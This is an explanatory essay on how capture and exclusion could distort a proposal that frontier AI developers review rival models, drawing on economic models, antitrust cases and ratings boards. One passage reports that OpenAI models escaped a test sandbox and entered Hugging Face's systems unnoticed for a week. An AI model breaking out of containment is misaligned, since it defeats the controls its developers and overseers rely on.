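# Regulatory capture when frontier AI developers test or vet rival models

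## What is being proposed, and what would count as capture?

Regulatory capture happens when rules or reviews meant to serve the public come to serve the companies they apply to. The term usually describes government agencies, but any reviewer, public or private, can be captured if its verdict is worth money to somebody. Capture became a practical question for artificial intelligence in the summer of 2026, when Elon Musk proposed that the leading AI companies test each other's models before release. Musk has his own AI company, xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Under his plan, the companies judging a new model would know a great deal about such models but would also stand to gain or lose from the verdict.

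### Musk's proposal

Musk has made the proposal twice, in different forms. In an interview that The Economist published on 23 July 2026, he suggested that competitors get a week or two of early access to each new model. The government would act only if a company flagged a problem and nobody was fixing it. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he also wanted the leading companies to talk every few weeks about safety and security, and that he said "immediately" when the interviewer asked when all this should start.

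In mid-September, Musk spoke by video to the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, and extended his proposal to more companies. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists the intended participants as xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies. Musk called China's participation indispensable, according to 东方财富网's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺* (2026), though Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, reported that same week that experts thought a sweeping US-China deal on AI unlikely. According to a partial transcript in 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, a developer would open its API (the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model) before launch so that competitors could run safety tests through it. Musk also took a softer line on government this time, saying that Congress might one day set up a regulator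 but that the companies could start without one.

The accounts differ on whose tests the companies would run. Abdullahi describes a "test harness", a shared set of evaluations, while in the transcript each company brings its own tools. This matters for capture because every model gets the same tests under a shared set, whereas a company that writes its own tests also chooses what to test and how thoroughly.

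Musk's main reason is that developers miss their own errors. He compared them to authors who can no longer see the mistakes in their own manuscript, and he worried that developers tune models to pass familiar tests without making them safer. His example was from July, when OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By Musk's account, OpenAI took a week to notice. The incident is decent evidence that a developer can overlook something serious, but weaker evidence for his remedy. The break-out happened during OpenAI's internal testing, and a competitor given two weeks of API access before launch would probably have arrived too late to see it.

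He also thinks competitors have a motive to find what the developer missed. He has never argued this at length. He came closest when he told The Economist that "competitors can keep each other honest", and at the All-In Summit he spoke of competitors "raising the alarm". The rest of the plan depends on this assumption, which is the one most open to doubt, because a company that profits from finding a real fault in a competitor's model can also profit from exaggerating a small one. His remaining reason is that officials who do not work at the frontier of AI lack the expertise to judge whether a model should be released.

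An obvious worry is theft. Ehsan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that a tester who can query a model can collect the answers needed for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. Musk replied that distillation would be visible in the logs.

By early December 2026 no company on Musk's list had publicly accepted the plan, as far as press reports show. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", but did not commit Microsoft to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for third-party evaluation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had expressed support for stronger safety measures, according to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). Neither statement was an offer to show xAI an unreleased model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working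 to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that, in the week of Musk's talk, OpenAI said it was working with the other two companies on a separate idea, an industry standards body. Musk may not see the two ideas as competing. He had already endorsed a similar body that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*.

OpenAI and Anthropic had come close to a deal of their own before Musk spoke. They briefly opened models to each other for joint safety testing in 2025, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* called rare. Early in 2026 their lawyers discussed a binding agreement to do it again, the subject of The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* relays the terms, under which each company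 would get API access to the other's commercially released models but not its unreleased ones, and both would promise to keep no data. The companies then dropped the deal "for unknown reasons", according to a podcast that Ehsan quotes. Ehsan suspects the lawyers stopped it because a written warning from a competitor would look terrible in a later lawsuit, which is plausible but a guess. The draft shows that even two willing companies withheld access before release, which Musk's plan depends on.

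It is unclear whether competition law prevents AI developers from coordinating on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff appear to have seen some need, since they proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Antitrust concerns would start when companies go beyond sharing warnings and agree that a competitor's model should wait.

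### What capture means

A captured reviewer gives answers that serve a company when they should serve the public. This definition excludes much of what people loosely call capture.

Capture can occur without any agreement between reviewer and developer. A reviewer who hopes to work for the developer next year, or whose employer competes with it, may slant a judgement and still sincerely believe the report. Bribery differs because someone pays for a particular verdict and both sides know it. Honest error differs because it doesn't depend on whose model is under review. A team with no biologist, for example, will miss biological hazards in any developer's model.

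Ordinary lobbying happens in the open and targets the people who write the rules. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI responds that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require. Even if Bores is right, OpenAI is lobbying against a rule, and legislators can hear the other side and vote. It would start to become capture if OpenAI gained a say in choosing the auditors and then got gentler audits.

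So what would one have to observe? Verdicts that follow the reviewer's interest when the facts are held constant. In symbols, a review is captured to the extent that

P(stop | facts, interest)

changes with the interest while the facts stay the same. A raw count of verdicts cannot show this. If xAI objected to four OpenAI models out of five and to none of its partners', OpenAI's models might simply be worse.

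A thought experiment shows how to hold the facts constant. Reviewers at an AI company receive 200 sets of test results, labeled at random so that 100 carry the name of a business partner and 100 the name of a rival. Suppose the reviewers would block 20 of the models labeled as the partner's and 40 of those labeled as the rival's. Random labeling makes the two groups about equal in quality, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about once in 500 tries, so we would conclude that the names influenced the verdicts. If the reviewers blocked 40 models in each group, they would be strict but not biased against the rival.

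Nobody could run this experiment cleanly on real frontier models, because there are too few of them and an expert may recognise a competitor's model from its answers. More practical checks can make the same comparison indirectly. A second tester with no stake can repeat a sample of the tests on the same models (a backcheck), or researchers can check whether a reviewer's standards change after its employer buys a share in the developer. Either check gives weaker evidence than the experiment would, and a single disputed verdict gives almost none.

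An intermediate case is bias that nobody intends. A company tends to build its safety tests around faults in its own earlier models, which it has since fixed, so those tests may find more problems in a competitor's model than in its own. Swapping the names on the files would not reveal this bias, because it is in the tests. It harms the competitor as much as a deliberately biased verdict would, but fixing it requires better tests, and replacing the evaluators would do little.

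Developers' interests can also shape the rules about which models need a review, before any testing begins. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would set the criteria for which models to evaluate. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA could become a barrier to entry and shut some competitors out of writing the standards, especially developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The test is again whether the founders would have chosen the same criteria if those criteria had applied to different companies.

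### Who can test a model

Rival review is one of five proposed arrangements, which differ in who holds which powers. The table shows the usual form of each, but actual contracts vary.

| Tester | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer (self-review) | The developer | The developer | The developer, which publishes what it likes | The developer |
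| A competitor (rival review, on Musk's plan) | Nobody: all participants test one another | Musk has not said; presumably each tester covers its own costs | The competitor, which can raise the alarm | The developer, with government as a last resort |
| A paid outside evaluator | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The evaluator and the developer, which negotiate over publication | The developer |
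| An industry body | The member companies, through whatever board they set up | The members | The body and the tested company; the rules settle the rest | The developer, unless the body's verdicts become binding |
| A government | Officials | Taxpayers | Officials and the developer | The developer, unless the law gives officials a veto |

Even when an outside evaluator replaces self-review, the developer often keeps some control over the result. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what such evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The concern may well be real, but a developer that can remove a paragraph to protect a secret can also remove one because it is embarrassing, and readers of the published version cannot tell why it was removed.

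The industry body does not exist yet. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Hassabis wants one that the industry funds and the federal government oversees, with voluntary reviews that could later become binding. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that SAFA, by contrast, would start without government oversight at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and that its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself.

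Government testing in the United States is voluntary too. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government look at unreleased models, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol for officials before its launch. OpenAI said it did not expect this to become standard practice.

As the last column of the table shows, the developer still decides whether to release under every arrangement as it stands. A biased verdict could still do harm, because ignoring it could expose the developer to lawsuits. If a company shipped a model after a competitor had raised a red flag, Musk said, "the liability in that case would be enormous". A future plaintiff could cite the warning whether or not it was fair, so a competitor could discourage a launch without a formal veto.

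### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can fail in either direction, and a company's interest can push it either way.

A reviewer makes a lenient error by passing a model that should be stopped. Suppose a reviewer finds that a model will walk a novice through breaking into a hospital's network. The reviewer's company has a large contract with the developer, so the reviewer describes the problem as minor in the report, and the model goes on sale.

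An exclusionary error stops or delays a model that should pass. Suppose a young company builds a model as safe as any on the market. An established competitor reviews it, finds a flaw that every current model shares, and reports it as severe. Responding to the report delays the launch by three months, and the company's customers sign with somebody else. Delay alone can do this harm because competitors release new models so often. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all did so within the month before Musk's July interview, so a model delayed by three months would probably have to compete with newer ones.

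The same group of reviewers can make both errors. Ehsan warns that two dominant companies certifying each other could raise barriers to entry without making anyone much safer. They would then be lenient with each other while excluding other companies. Ehsan also notes that mandatory cross-testing would add a fixed cost to every launch, which large companies absorb more easily than small ones. Incumbents might welcome that cost, but it is not an exclusionary error, because it would burden newcomers even if every verdict were correct.

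Wrongly holding back a safe model is also harder to detect than wrongly passing a dangerous one. If a dangerous model is released, the harm may show up in the news, and investigators can go back and read the reviewer's report. Holding back a safe model leaves no incident to investigate, and the company's claim that its model was safe is weak evidence because it would say so either way.

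## When would a rival's verdict be too lenient or too harsh?

Economists have modelled both errors since the 1970s, mostly for industries with a government regulator. Their papers suggest that a company could be too lenient with one competitor and too harsh with another, depending largely on whether the competitor can retaliate.

### Why companies may want regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. For most of the twentieth century, most economists had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. A rule that keeps out newcomers is worth a great deal to a few established companies, while each customer loses too little to bother fighting it. Stigler thought companies would often prefer such a rule to cash, because newcomers would claim a share of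 any subsidy. US quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and he reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

Stigler's most useful example for AI concerns trucks. By the early 1930s every US state limited their weight, and heavy trucks damage roads. But Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station and only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Road damage can hardly explain that difference. Across the country, weight limits were looser where the average rail haul was longer, which is where trucks threatened the railways least. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, so concern about road damage had some influence too. A safety threshold for AI models could likewise have a real purpose but be set at a level that favors a competitor of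 the developer being tested. Stigler's other evidence was weaker. When he tried to explain which states licensed occupations first, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust.

Stigler also overstated industry's role in creating regulation. In Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman points out that industries often resist new regulation, as they did the labour reforms of the New Deal. Once a regulator exists, though, the industry usually has a large say in what it does. If Peltzman is right, who runs a review of AI models a few years after it begins matters more than who proposed it.

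His amendment also weakens the objection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. Hewlett Packard was one exception. It pushed for stricter environmental controls, which Lancieri and Zingales describe as a way to raise rivals' costs. Even a company that opposed a review may later find it useful.

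### Making competitors' costs rise

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) provides a theory of Hewlett Packard's tactic. It compares the tactic with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until a competitor gives up, hoping to profit later. Raising a competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, because a competitor with higher costs sells less, and it is profitable even if the competitor survives. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may exclude competitors while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

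In their model one dominant company faces many small ones. Raising costs for everybody is profitable for the dominant company if

k × (rise in the small companies' marginal cost) > rise in the dominant company's average cost

Suppose a safety review raises marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer, by $4 for the small companies and $1 for the dominant company. Let k be the fraction of the small companies' increase that ends up in the market price. If k is one half, the price rises by $2, and the dominant company makes an extra $1 on each customer it keeps. k is lower when customers readily buy less at higher prices, and when the small companies have little of the market. A company that already dominates the market completely therefore gains little from raising their costs.

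Frontier AI fits this economic model imperfectly, since several large companies compete on release dates and quality as well as price. But a reviewer spends almost nothing to report a flaw in a competitor's model, and only the competitor is delayed. Testing may still be worthwhile. Salop and Scheffman allow that customers can benefit overall from a costly measure if it also makes the product worth more to them, as a good safety test might.

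### Why a supervisor keeps quiet

A company that profits from a competitor's trouble should be eager to report it, so leniency needs a different explanation. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991), Laffont and Tirole worked out when a supervisor will side with the company it supervises. In their model, Congress regulates a monopoly without knowing its costs. An agency investigates and sometimes finds proof that the costs are low, which would let Congress cut the monopoly's profit. The agency can hand over the proof or pretend that it found nothing, but it cannot forge evidence.

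The monopoly will pay for silence only when the proof would hurt it. To keep the agency honest, Congress has to outbid the monopoly:

reward for reporting ≥ (monopoly's gain from silence) / (1 + λ)

Here λ measures how inefficient favours are. Giving the agency something worth $1 costs the monopoly $(1 + λ), because bribes carry legal risks and favours such as dinners are worth less to the recipient than cash. If the agency's silence is worth $50 million to the monopoly and λ is 1, Congress must offer the agency at least $25 million to reveal the secret. Congress can also make the secret less valuable. In the model, it does so by weakening the monopoly's incentive to cut costs, which wastes some money.

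Every error in this model is too lenient, because the agency can only hide findings. To wrongly exclude a rival, a reviewer must be able to invent or exaggerate findings, so the harm a hostile reviewer can do depends on whether others can reproduce its results.

Rival review changes the incentives both to report flaws and to stay silent about them. Congress has to pay its agency to speak up, whereas a competitor benefits in the market when the other company's launch is delayed. But companies that review each other also find it unusually easy to trade favours by staying silent about each other's flaws. No money changes hands, so investigators have no payment to trace.

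### Two incumbents that review each other

An example shows when silence wins. All its figures are invented.

Two incumbents review each other's models at every release, and each model has one flaw worth reporting. A company that reports the other's flaw earns G = $30 million from the resulting delay, and the other company loses L = $50 million. L is larger than G because some of the lost customers go to a third company or buy nothing. The table shows one company's result in a single round, in millions of dollars.

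| | The other stays silent | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| It stays silent | 0 | −50 |
| It reports | +30 | −20 |

In a single round, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by reporting, whatever the other does, but each loses $20 million if both report and nothing if both stay silent.

Repetition provides a way out. Suppose each company stays silent until the other reports a flaw, and from then on always reports. Let d be the weight a company gives to the next round, so that $1 million next time counts as d million now. A company that breaks the silence earns G now and G − L in every later round, which adds up to

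G + (d + d² + d³ + …)(G − L) = G + d(G − L)/(1 − d)

Staying silent earns zero. So silence is stable as long as this sum is no greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − d reduces that condition to dL ≥ G, or

d ≥ G/L = 30/50 = 0.6

The companies can reach this outcome without agreeing to it or discussing it. Because releases are only months apart, most companies would probably give the next round a weight well above 0.6. The exception is a company that expects the current release to decide the whole race, since it has little reason to care about later rounds.

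Now suppose that concealment sometimes comes to light. Let P be the expected penalty for each flaw a company conceals, whether through fines, lawsuits or a government threat to take over the reviewing. Silence then costs P in every round, a total of P/(1 − d), and it is stable only if

dL ≥ G + P

At d = 0.8, the left side is $40 million, so a penalty P above $10 million deters concealment. P is an average over all concealed flaws, including those never caught, so if a backcheck catches one concealment in 20, the fine for each one caught has to exceed $200 million.

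An entrant that reviews nobody is in a much worse position. It cannot retaliate, so an incumbent that reports its flaw gains G and loses nothing later, whatever the value of d. If the flaw is trivial, the incumbent still gains by calling it serious. The penalty P does not prevent this because it applies only to concealment, and it even gives the incumbent a respectable excuse for severity. Preventing exaggeration would take a separate penalty for false alarms. Letting the entrant review the incumbents in return would give it some protection, but also a reason to join them in concealing flaws.

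### How far the example holds

Whether a company stays silent depends largely on the gap between G and L. If two companies had the market to themselves, most of the customers one lost would go to the other, and G would approach L. At G = $45 million, silence requires d to be at least 0.9. A company with few customers has little to lose from a report on its own models. If its L is below its G, no threat of retaliation will keep it quiet.

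At d = 0.8, retaliation must also last at least three rounds to sustain the silence. Two rounds cost the company that broke the silence $28.8 million in present value, less than the $30 million it earned. A third round raises the cost to about $39 million.

Not every model has a serious flaw. If only half do, an honest competitor can retaliate only half the time, and the threshold for d rises from 0.6 to 0.75. A dishonest competitor can retaliate every time by exaggerating. A loose standard of proof therefore does damage in two ways: it lets incumbents exclude an entrant, and it makes their threats against each other more credible.

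The example has two reviewers, but Musk's list has at least five companies, and all of them would have to stay silent. If the reports were anonymous, a developer would also struggle to tell which reviewer to punish.

The figures so far leave out accidents that a concealed flaw could cause. The reviewer might suffer along with the developer if an accident made customers distrust all AI companies or led the government to crack down on the whole industry. A 1% chance of an accident that costs the reviewer $1 billion works like a $10 million penalty, which at d = 0.8 is exactly the penalty at which the reviewer would start to speak up. It is hard to say whether real companies face anything like that cost. An accident could also send the developer's customers to the reviewer, which would make silence more attractive.

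Whether a rival's verdict is too lenient or too harsh depends largely on how well outsiders can tell the companies apart. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993; journal version 1996), Tirole modelled groups whose members' track records outsiders see only imperfectly, so they judge each member partly by the group's past behaviour. Under some conditions, a single bad period permanently ruins the group's reputation. Newcomers inherit the distrust and gain nothing by behaving well, so they behave badly and the distrust continues.

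If the public lumps AI companies together in this way, each has a reason to hide a competitor's failure. This is an inference from Tirole's model, as he did not study members who review one another. A group may instead protect its reputation by removing its worst members, as a firm does in his paper when it fires workers who make shoddy goods. AI companies cannot fire a competitor, so hiding its failure is more tempting, at least when nobody else is likely to find it. In a footnote on corrupt officials, Tirole describes colleagues who hesitate to denounce one another for fear of being exposed in return, which is nearly the same mechanism as in the repeated-review example.

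### Capture without bad intent

Real reviewers may go easy on a developer without making the calculations that companies make in these models. Gautier and Agrell, in *A Theory of Soft Capture*, call the evidence for bribery and for "revolving doors" (moves between a regulator and the industry) scarce and inconclusive. They look instead at the information that passes from company to regulator. Producing independent information is expensive, so a regulator may approve what the company supplies. The company benefits because it can keep its information vague, and neither side has to promise the other anything. A competitor with two weeks of API access would face the same temptation to rely on the developer's account of how it built and tested the model.

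AI may be especially prone to regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) finds three conditions in AI that favour it: rapid innovation, a wide information gap between industry and regulators, and concentrated resources.

Shared assumptions can have a similar effect. Georgetown Law's *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* describes how personal relationships and shared norms can nudge regulators towards the industry's side. Engineers at competing AI companies probably have more in common with one another than with regulators. Musk's comparison with an author's manuscript works only if the second reader brings a different perspective, but a competitor's engineers may well have learned which risks to take seriously from the same papers and former colleagues. A shared blind spot is an honest error, but it starts to become capture when the shared belief saves the reviewers'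 employers money, such as the belief that an expensive test is unnecessary, and the reviewers would otherwise have questioned it.

Job prospects also encourage leniency. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who warned that being too strict with contractors may damage an officer's chances of a second career. In a field as small as frontier AI, the same worry could make a tester lenient even when the employer would prefer a harsh report. Shareholdings can have the opposite effect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on frontier AI own equity in frontier companies, and a reviewer with shares in one company may gain when another does badly.

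The best evidence on which of these channels matter in AI policy comes from interviews. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), held 17 of them in January and February 2024, mostly with US experts in government, research and civil society. They invited nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most at the time. The most common answers were:

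| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: influencing which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: deference to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The experts often named the subtler channels of influence. More of them named agenda-setting than open advocacy, and control over information was close behind. These counts reflect opinions about a list of channels that the interviewers supplied, so they don't measure how much any channel changed a decision. The experts were also discussing legislation and regulation rather than tests of particular models. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

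Most also feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all, more than the barriers to entry that worried Stigler. By contrast, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that campaigners can persuade lawmakers to see a new technology mainly as a source of harm, and that incumbents can then shape the resulting rules to raise their rivals' costs. Both problems can occur together because a rule can be lenient towards the companies that helped write it and harsh towards everyone else.

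In a larger, broader and more recent study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most frequent categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. But a company that breaks copyright law has not thereby captured anyone in the sense that matters for model reviews. News articles also over-represent what journalists find newsworthy, and they would rarely report a quiet understanding between two reviewers. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

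### The case for rivalry

Many of these softer pressures are weaker when the reviewer is a competitor. A regulator may depend on the developer for information, and a paid evaluator may depend on it for fees. A competitor has its own models and experts, and its management wants to find problems, though its employees may still want jobs at the developer.

A hostile reviewer can be useful without being trustworthy. Finding a dangerous flaw in a frontier model can take weeks of skilled work, but checking a reported flaw is often much quicker, because someone else can follow the same steps and see whether the model misbehaves. Courts rely on opposing lawyers in roughly this way without expecting them to be impartial. If every report had to include the steps to reproduce the flaw, a competitor could not easily invent one. It could still exaggerate how much a flaw matters, which is a good reason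 to let someone else judge that.

Competition also makes collusion fragile. Incumbents can hide a flaw only if every reviewer who finds it keeps quiet, and a trailing company with few customers to lose could gain by disclosing it. Including Chinese companies, as Musk insists, might help because they and their American competitors have less of a shared reputation to protect.

All of this works only if someone neutral can check a report quickly. A false alarm that takes a month to refute still sets the developer back a month, and the reviewer's company profits from the delay. In Musk's plan, the government is the only neutral judge, and it steps in only as a last resort.

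## What has happened when competitors judged each other's products?

The US Supreme Court has ruled on several disputes in which a company or a professional accused competitors of abusing a review of safety or quality. It decided all of them under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably and lets most winning plaintiffs collect three times their losses. The reviewers lost all five of the cases closest to AI developers vetting rival models.

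### Five court cases

Radiant Burners, a small manufacturer, sold a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of competing burners, ran a testing laboratory and gave approved appliances a seal. According to Radiant Burners, the association twice refused it the seal, although its burner was safer and more efficient than some that had one. The utilities then refused to supply gas for the unapproved burner, which made it useless. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that the company had described an illegal boycott and could pursue its claim. At that stage the Court had to assume the company's account was true, so the ruling is not evidence that the burner was safe or efficient. But the case shows how a private group's refusal to approve a product can keep it off the market when other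 companies act on that refusal. A competitor's report on an AI model could have the same effect if cloud companies or insurers refused to deal with a model that had a bad one.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a company that used a safety code against a newcomer. Most states had adopted the society's boiler code, which required a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler's water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 Hydrolevel, whose version had a time delay, won over one of McDonnell & Miller's important customers.

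John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and a colleague met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay would comply. The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman to answer, and James helped draft the reply, which warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. Nobody had tested Hydrolevel's device to prepare the reply, and the letter did not name it. McDonnell & Miller then used the reply to turn customers away from Hydrolevel. After Hydrolevel complained, the society confirmed in 1972 that the code did not ban time delays, but customers remained wary.

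The Supreme Court held the society liable by six votes to three, although the society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The majority reasoned that liability would give the society a motive to police its volunteers. An AI standards body whose committees include developers' employees could face the same liability.

The steel companies in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) blocked approval of a rival's product by recruiting voters. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, and wanted the National Fire Protection Association to approve it in an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. One of the association's expert panels had agreed, but the proposal still had to pass a vote at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 new members to vote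 against it. They spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' membership, registration and attendance. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

A jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and that it believed, at least in part, that plastic conduit was unsafe. It also found that Allied meant to harm Indian Head. Allied argued that it had only tried to influence legislation, which antitrust law permits. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two because the association was a private body and many of its members had a financial interest in its decisions. The jury's findings make it hard to sort reviewers into honest and dishonest ones. An AI company could likewise believe a competitor's model is dangerous and still mainly want to delay it.

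*Patrick v. Burget* (1988) concerned doctors' peer review of a competitor. Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, a town of about 10,000 people with a single hospital. He turned down a partnership at the Astoria Clinic and set up a competing practice. Most of the hospital's doctors belonged to the clinic, and in 1981 they began a review of his work that was likely to end his right to practise at the hospital. He resigned before it finished. A jury awarded him $650,000 on his antitrust claims, before the damages were tripled. An appeals court called the doctors' conduct "shabby, unprincipled and unprofessional" but ruled that Oregon's peer-review system shielded them from antitrust law. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, because no state official had the power to review and overrule the doctors' decisions.

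Official status did not protect the dental board from antitrust law in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). The board was a state agency, but six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauticians and shopping-mall kiosks started whitening teeth cheaply, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about injuries. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and the cheap services disappeared. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that a board controlled by active members of the profession can claim immunity from antitrust law only if the state actually supervises it. By the same reasoning, a government that wanted to extend this immunity to AI developers reviewing rivals' models would have to supervise the reviews itself.

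### What the cases cannot show

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often competitors review each other honestly. If a committee answers a thousand questions fairly and one unfairly, only the unfair answer is likely to reach court. Some abuses never reach court either, because the victim cannot afford to sue or never discovers who wrote the review. Hydrolevel learned about the damaging letter from a former customer, and the letter's origins drew wider attention only through a newspaper article and Senate hearings.

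All five cases involve exclusion, because a company whose product passes review too easily has no reason to sue. A patient injured by a surgeon whose colleagues had protected him would normally sue for malpractice, and that case would not appear in a search of antitrust law. The five cases are therefore not evidence that competitors are more often too harsh than too lenient.

Courts sometimes side with the reviewers. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a maker of rods for oil pumps complained that the institute had delayed certifying its product. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the institute, reasoning that a trade association may evaluate products and publish its opinion if it does not force anyone to follow it. On that reasoning, Musk's plan is fairly safe legally as long as the testers only warn of problems.

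### Film and game ratings

According to 华尔街见闻, Musk said at the All-In Summit that having competitors grade one another had worked fairly well in films and video games, and he cited the ratings Hollywood introduced to fend off government censorship.

Parents, not rival studios, rate American films. They work for a ratings board that the studios' trade association, now called the Motion Picture Association, has run with cinema owners since 1968. The board charges distributors a fee for each film. Competitors take part only when a distributor appeals a rating, because studio and cinema executives have sat on the appeals board. The video game industry's rating board, created in 1994 after Senate hearings on violent games, also uses its own raters. Both systems are closer to Hassabis's industry-funded body than to review by rivals.

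The film board's ratings can still show whether reviewers go easy on the companies that fund them. David Waguespack and Olav Sorenson's *The Ratings Game* (2011) compared films with similar content and found that those from the association's member studios tended to get less restrictive ratings than independent films. This comparison is about as close as real data come to an experiment that swaps the company names on a set of test results. The difference in ratings matters commercially because an R rating keeps out anyone under 17 who comes without a parent or guardian.

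Favouritism is only one possible cause. Measures of how much sex, violence and swearing a film contains miss its tone, and the big studios have more practice at cutting a film to get the rating they want. They may also get more help from the ratings board. In the documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* (2006), Matt Stone recalled that the board gave him no specific advice when his independent film *Orgazmo* received an NC-17, the harshest rating. When he and Trey Parker made the *South Park* film for Paramount, the board told them in detail what to change to get an R. This is one film-maker's memory of two films, but it suggests how incumbents could benefit without any rater applying a looser standard. An AI tester could give a partner the same advantage by telling it exactly which answers to fix, while telling a newcomer only that it had failed.

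Ratings must also be enforced, and the record on enforcement is better. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer and competition law, repeatedly sent unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16 to try to buy entertainment that the industry selling it considered unsuitable for them. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Survey published | Video games rated M (17 and over) | Cinema tickets for R-rated films | Music labelled as explicit |
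|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 46% | 85% |
| 2006 | 42% | 39% | 76% |
| 2013 | 13% | 24% | 47% |

Compliance improved in all three industries, most of all in games. The surveys probably helped, since they let the public compare industries and embarrassed the worst performers. But there was no control group, and game sellers were also trying to avoid state laws that would have fined them. The figures also don't show whether the ratings were right, since a shop can refuse to sell an M-rated game to a child even if the game should have had a different rating. The FTC independently checked one part of a private system, and nobody has offered to do the same for Musk's.

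Testing an AI model for catastrophic risk is much harder than rating a film. A rater can watch the whole film that audiences will see, but a tester sees only a tiny sample of the answers a model could give. A dangerous ability may appear only when somebody asks in the right way or connects the model to other software. Mistakes can also do more harm. A film with too mild a rating may upset some children before the board corrects the rating, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to help people make a biological weapon.

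One scandal in the games industry more closely resembles the AI problem. In 2005 hobbyists found a sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* that the developer had disabled but left in the game's files. The raters had missed it because they relied on the publisher to describe the game's content and supply footage of the most extreme parts. The board changed the rating to Adults Only and large retailers pulled the game, but only after it had sold millions of copies. The delay did limited damage because the hidden content was only a sex scene.

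### Google's Project Zero

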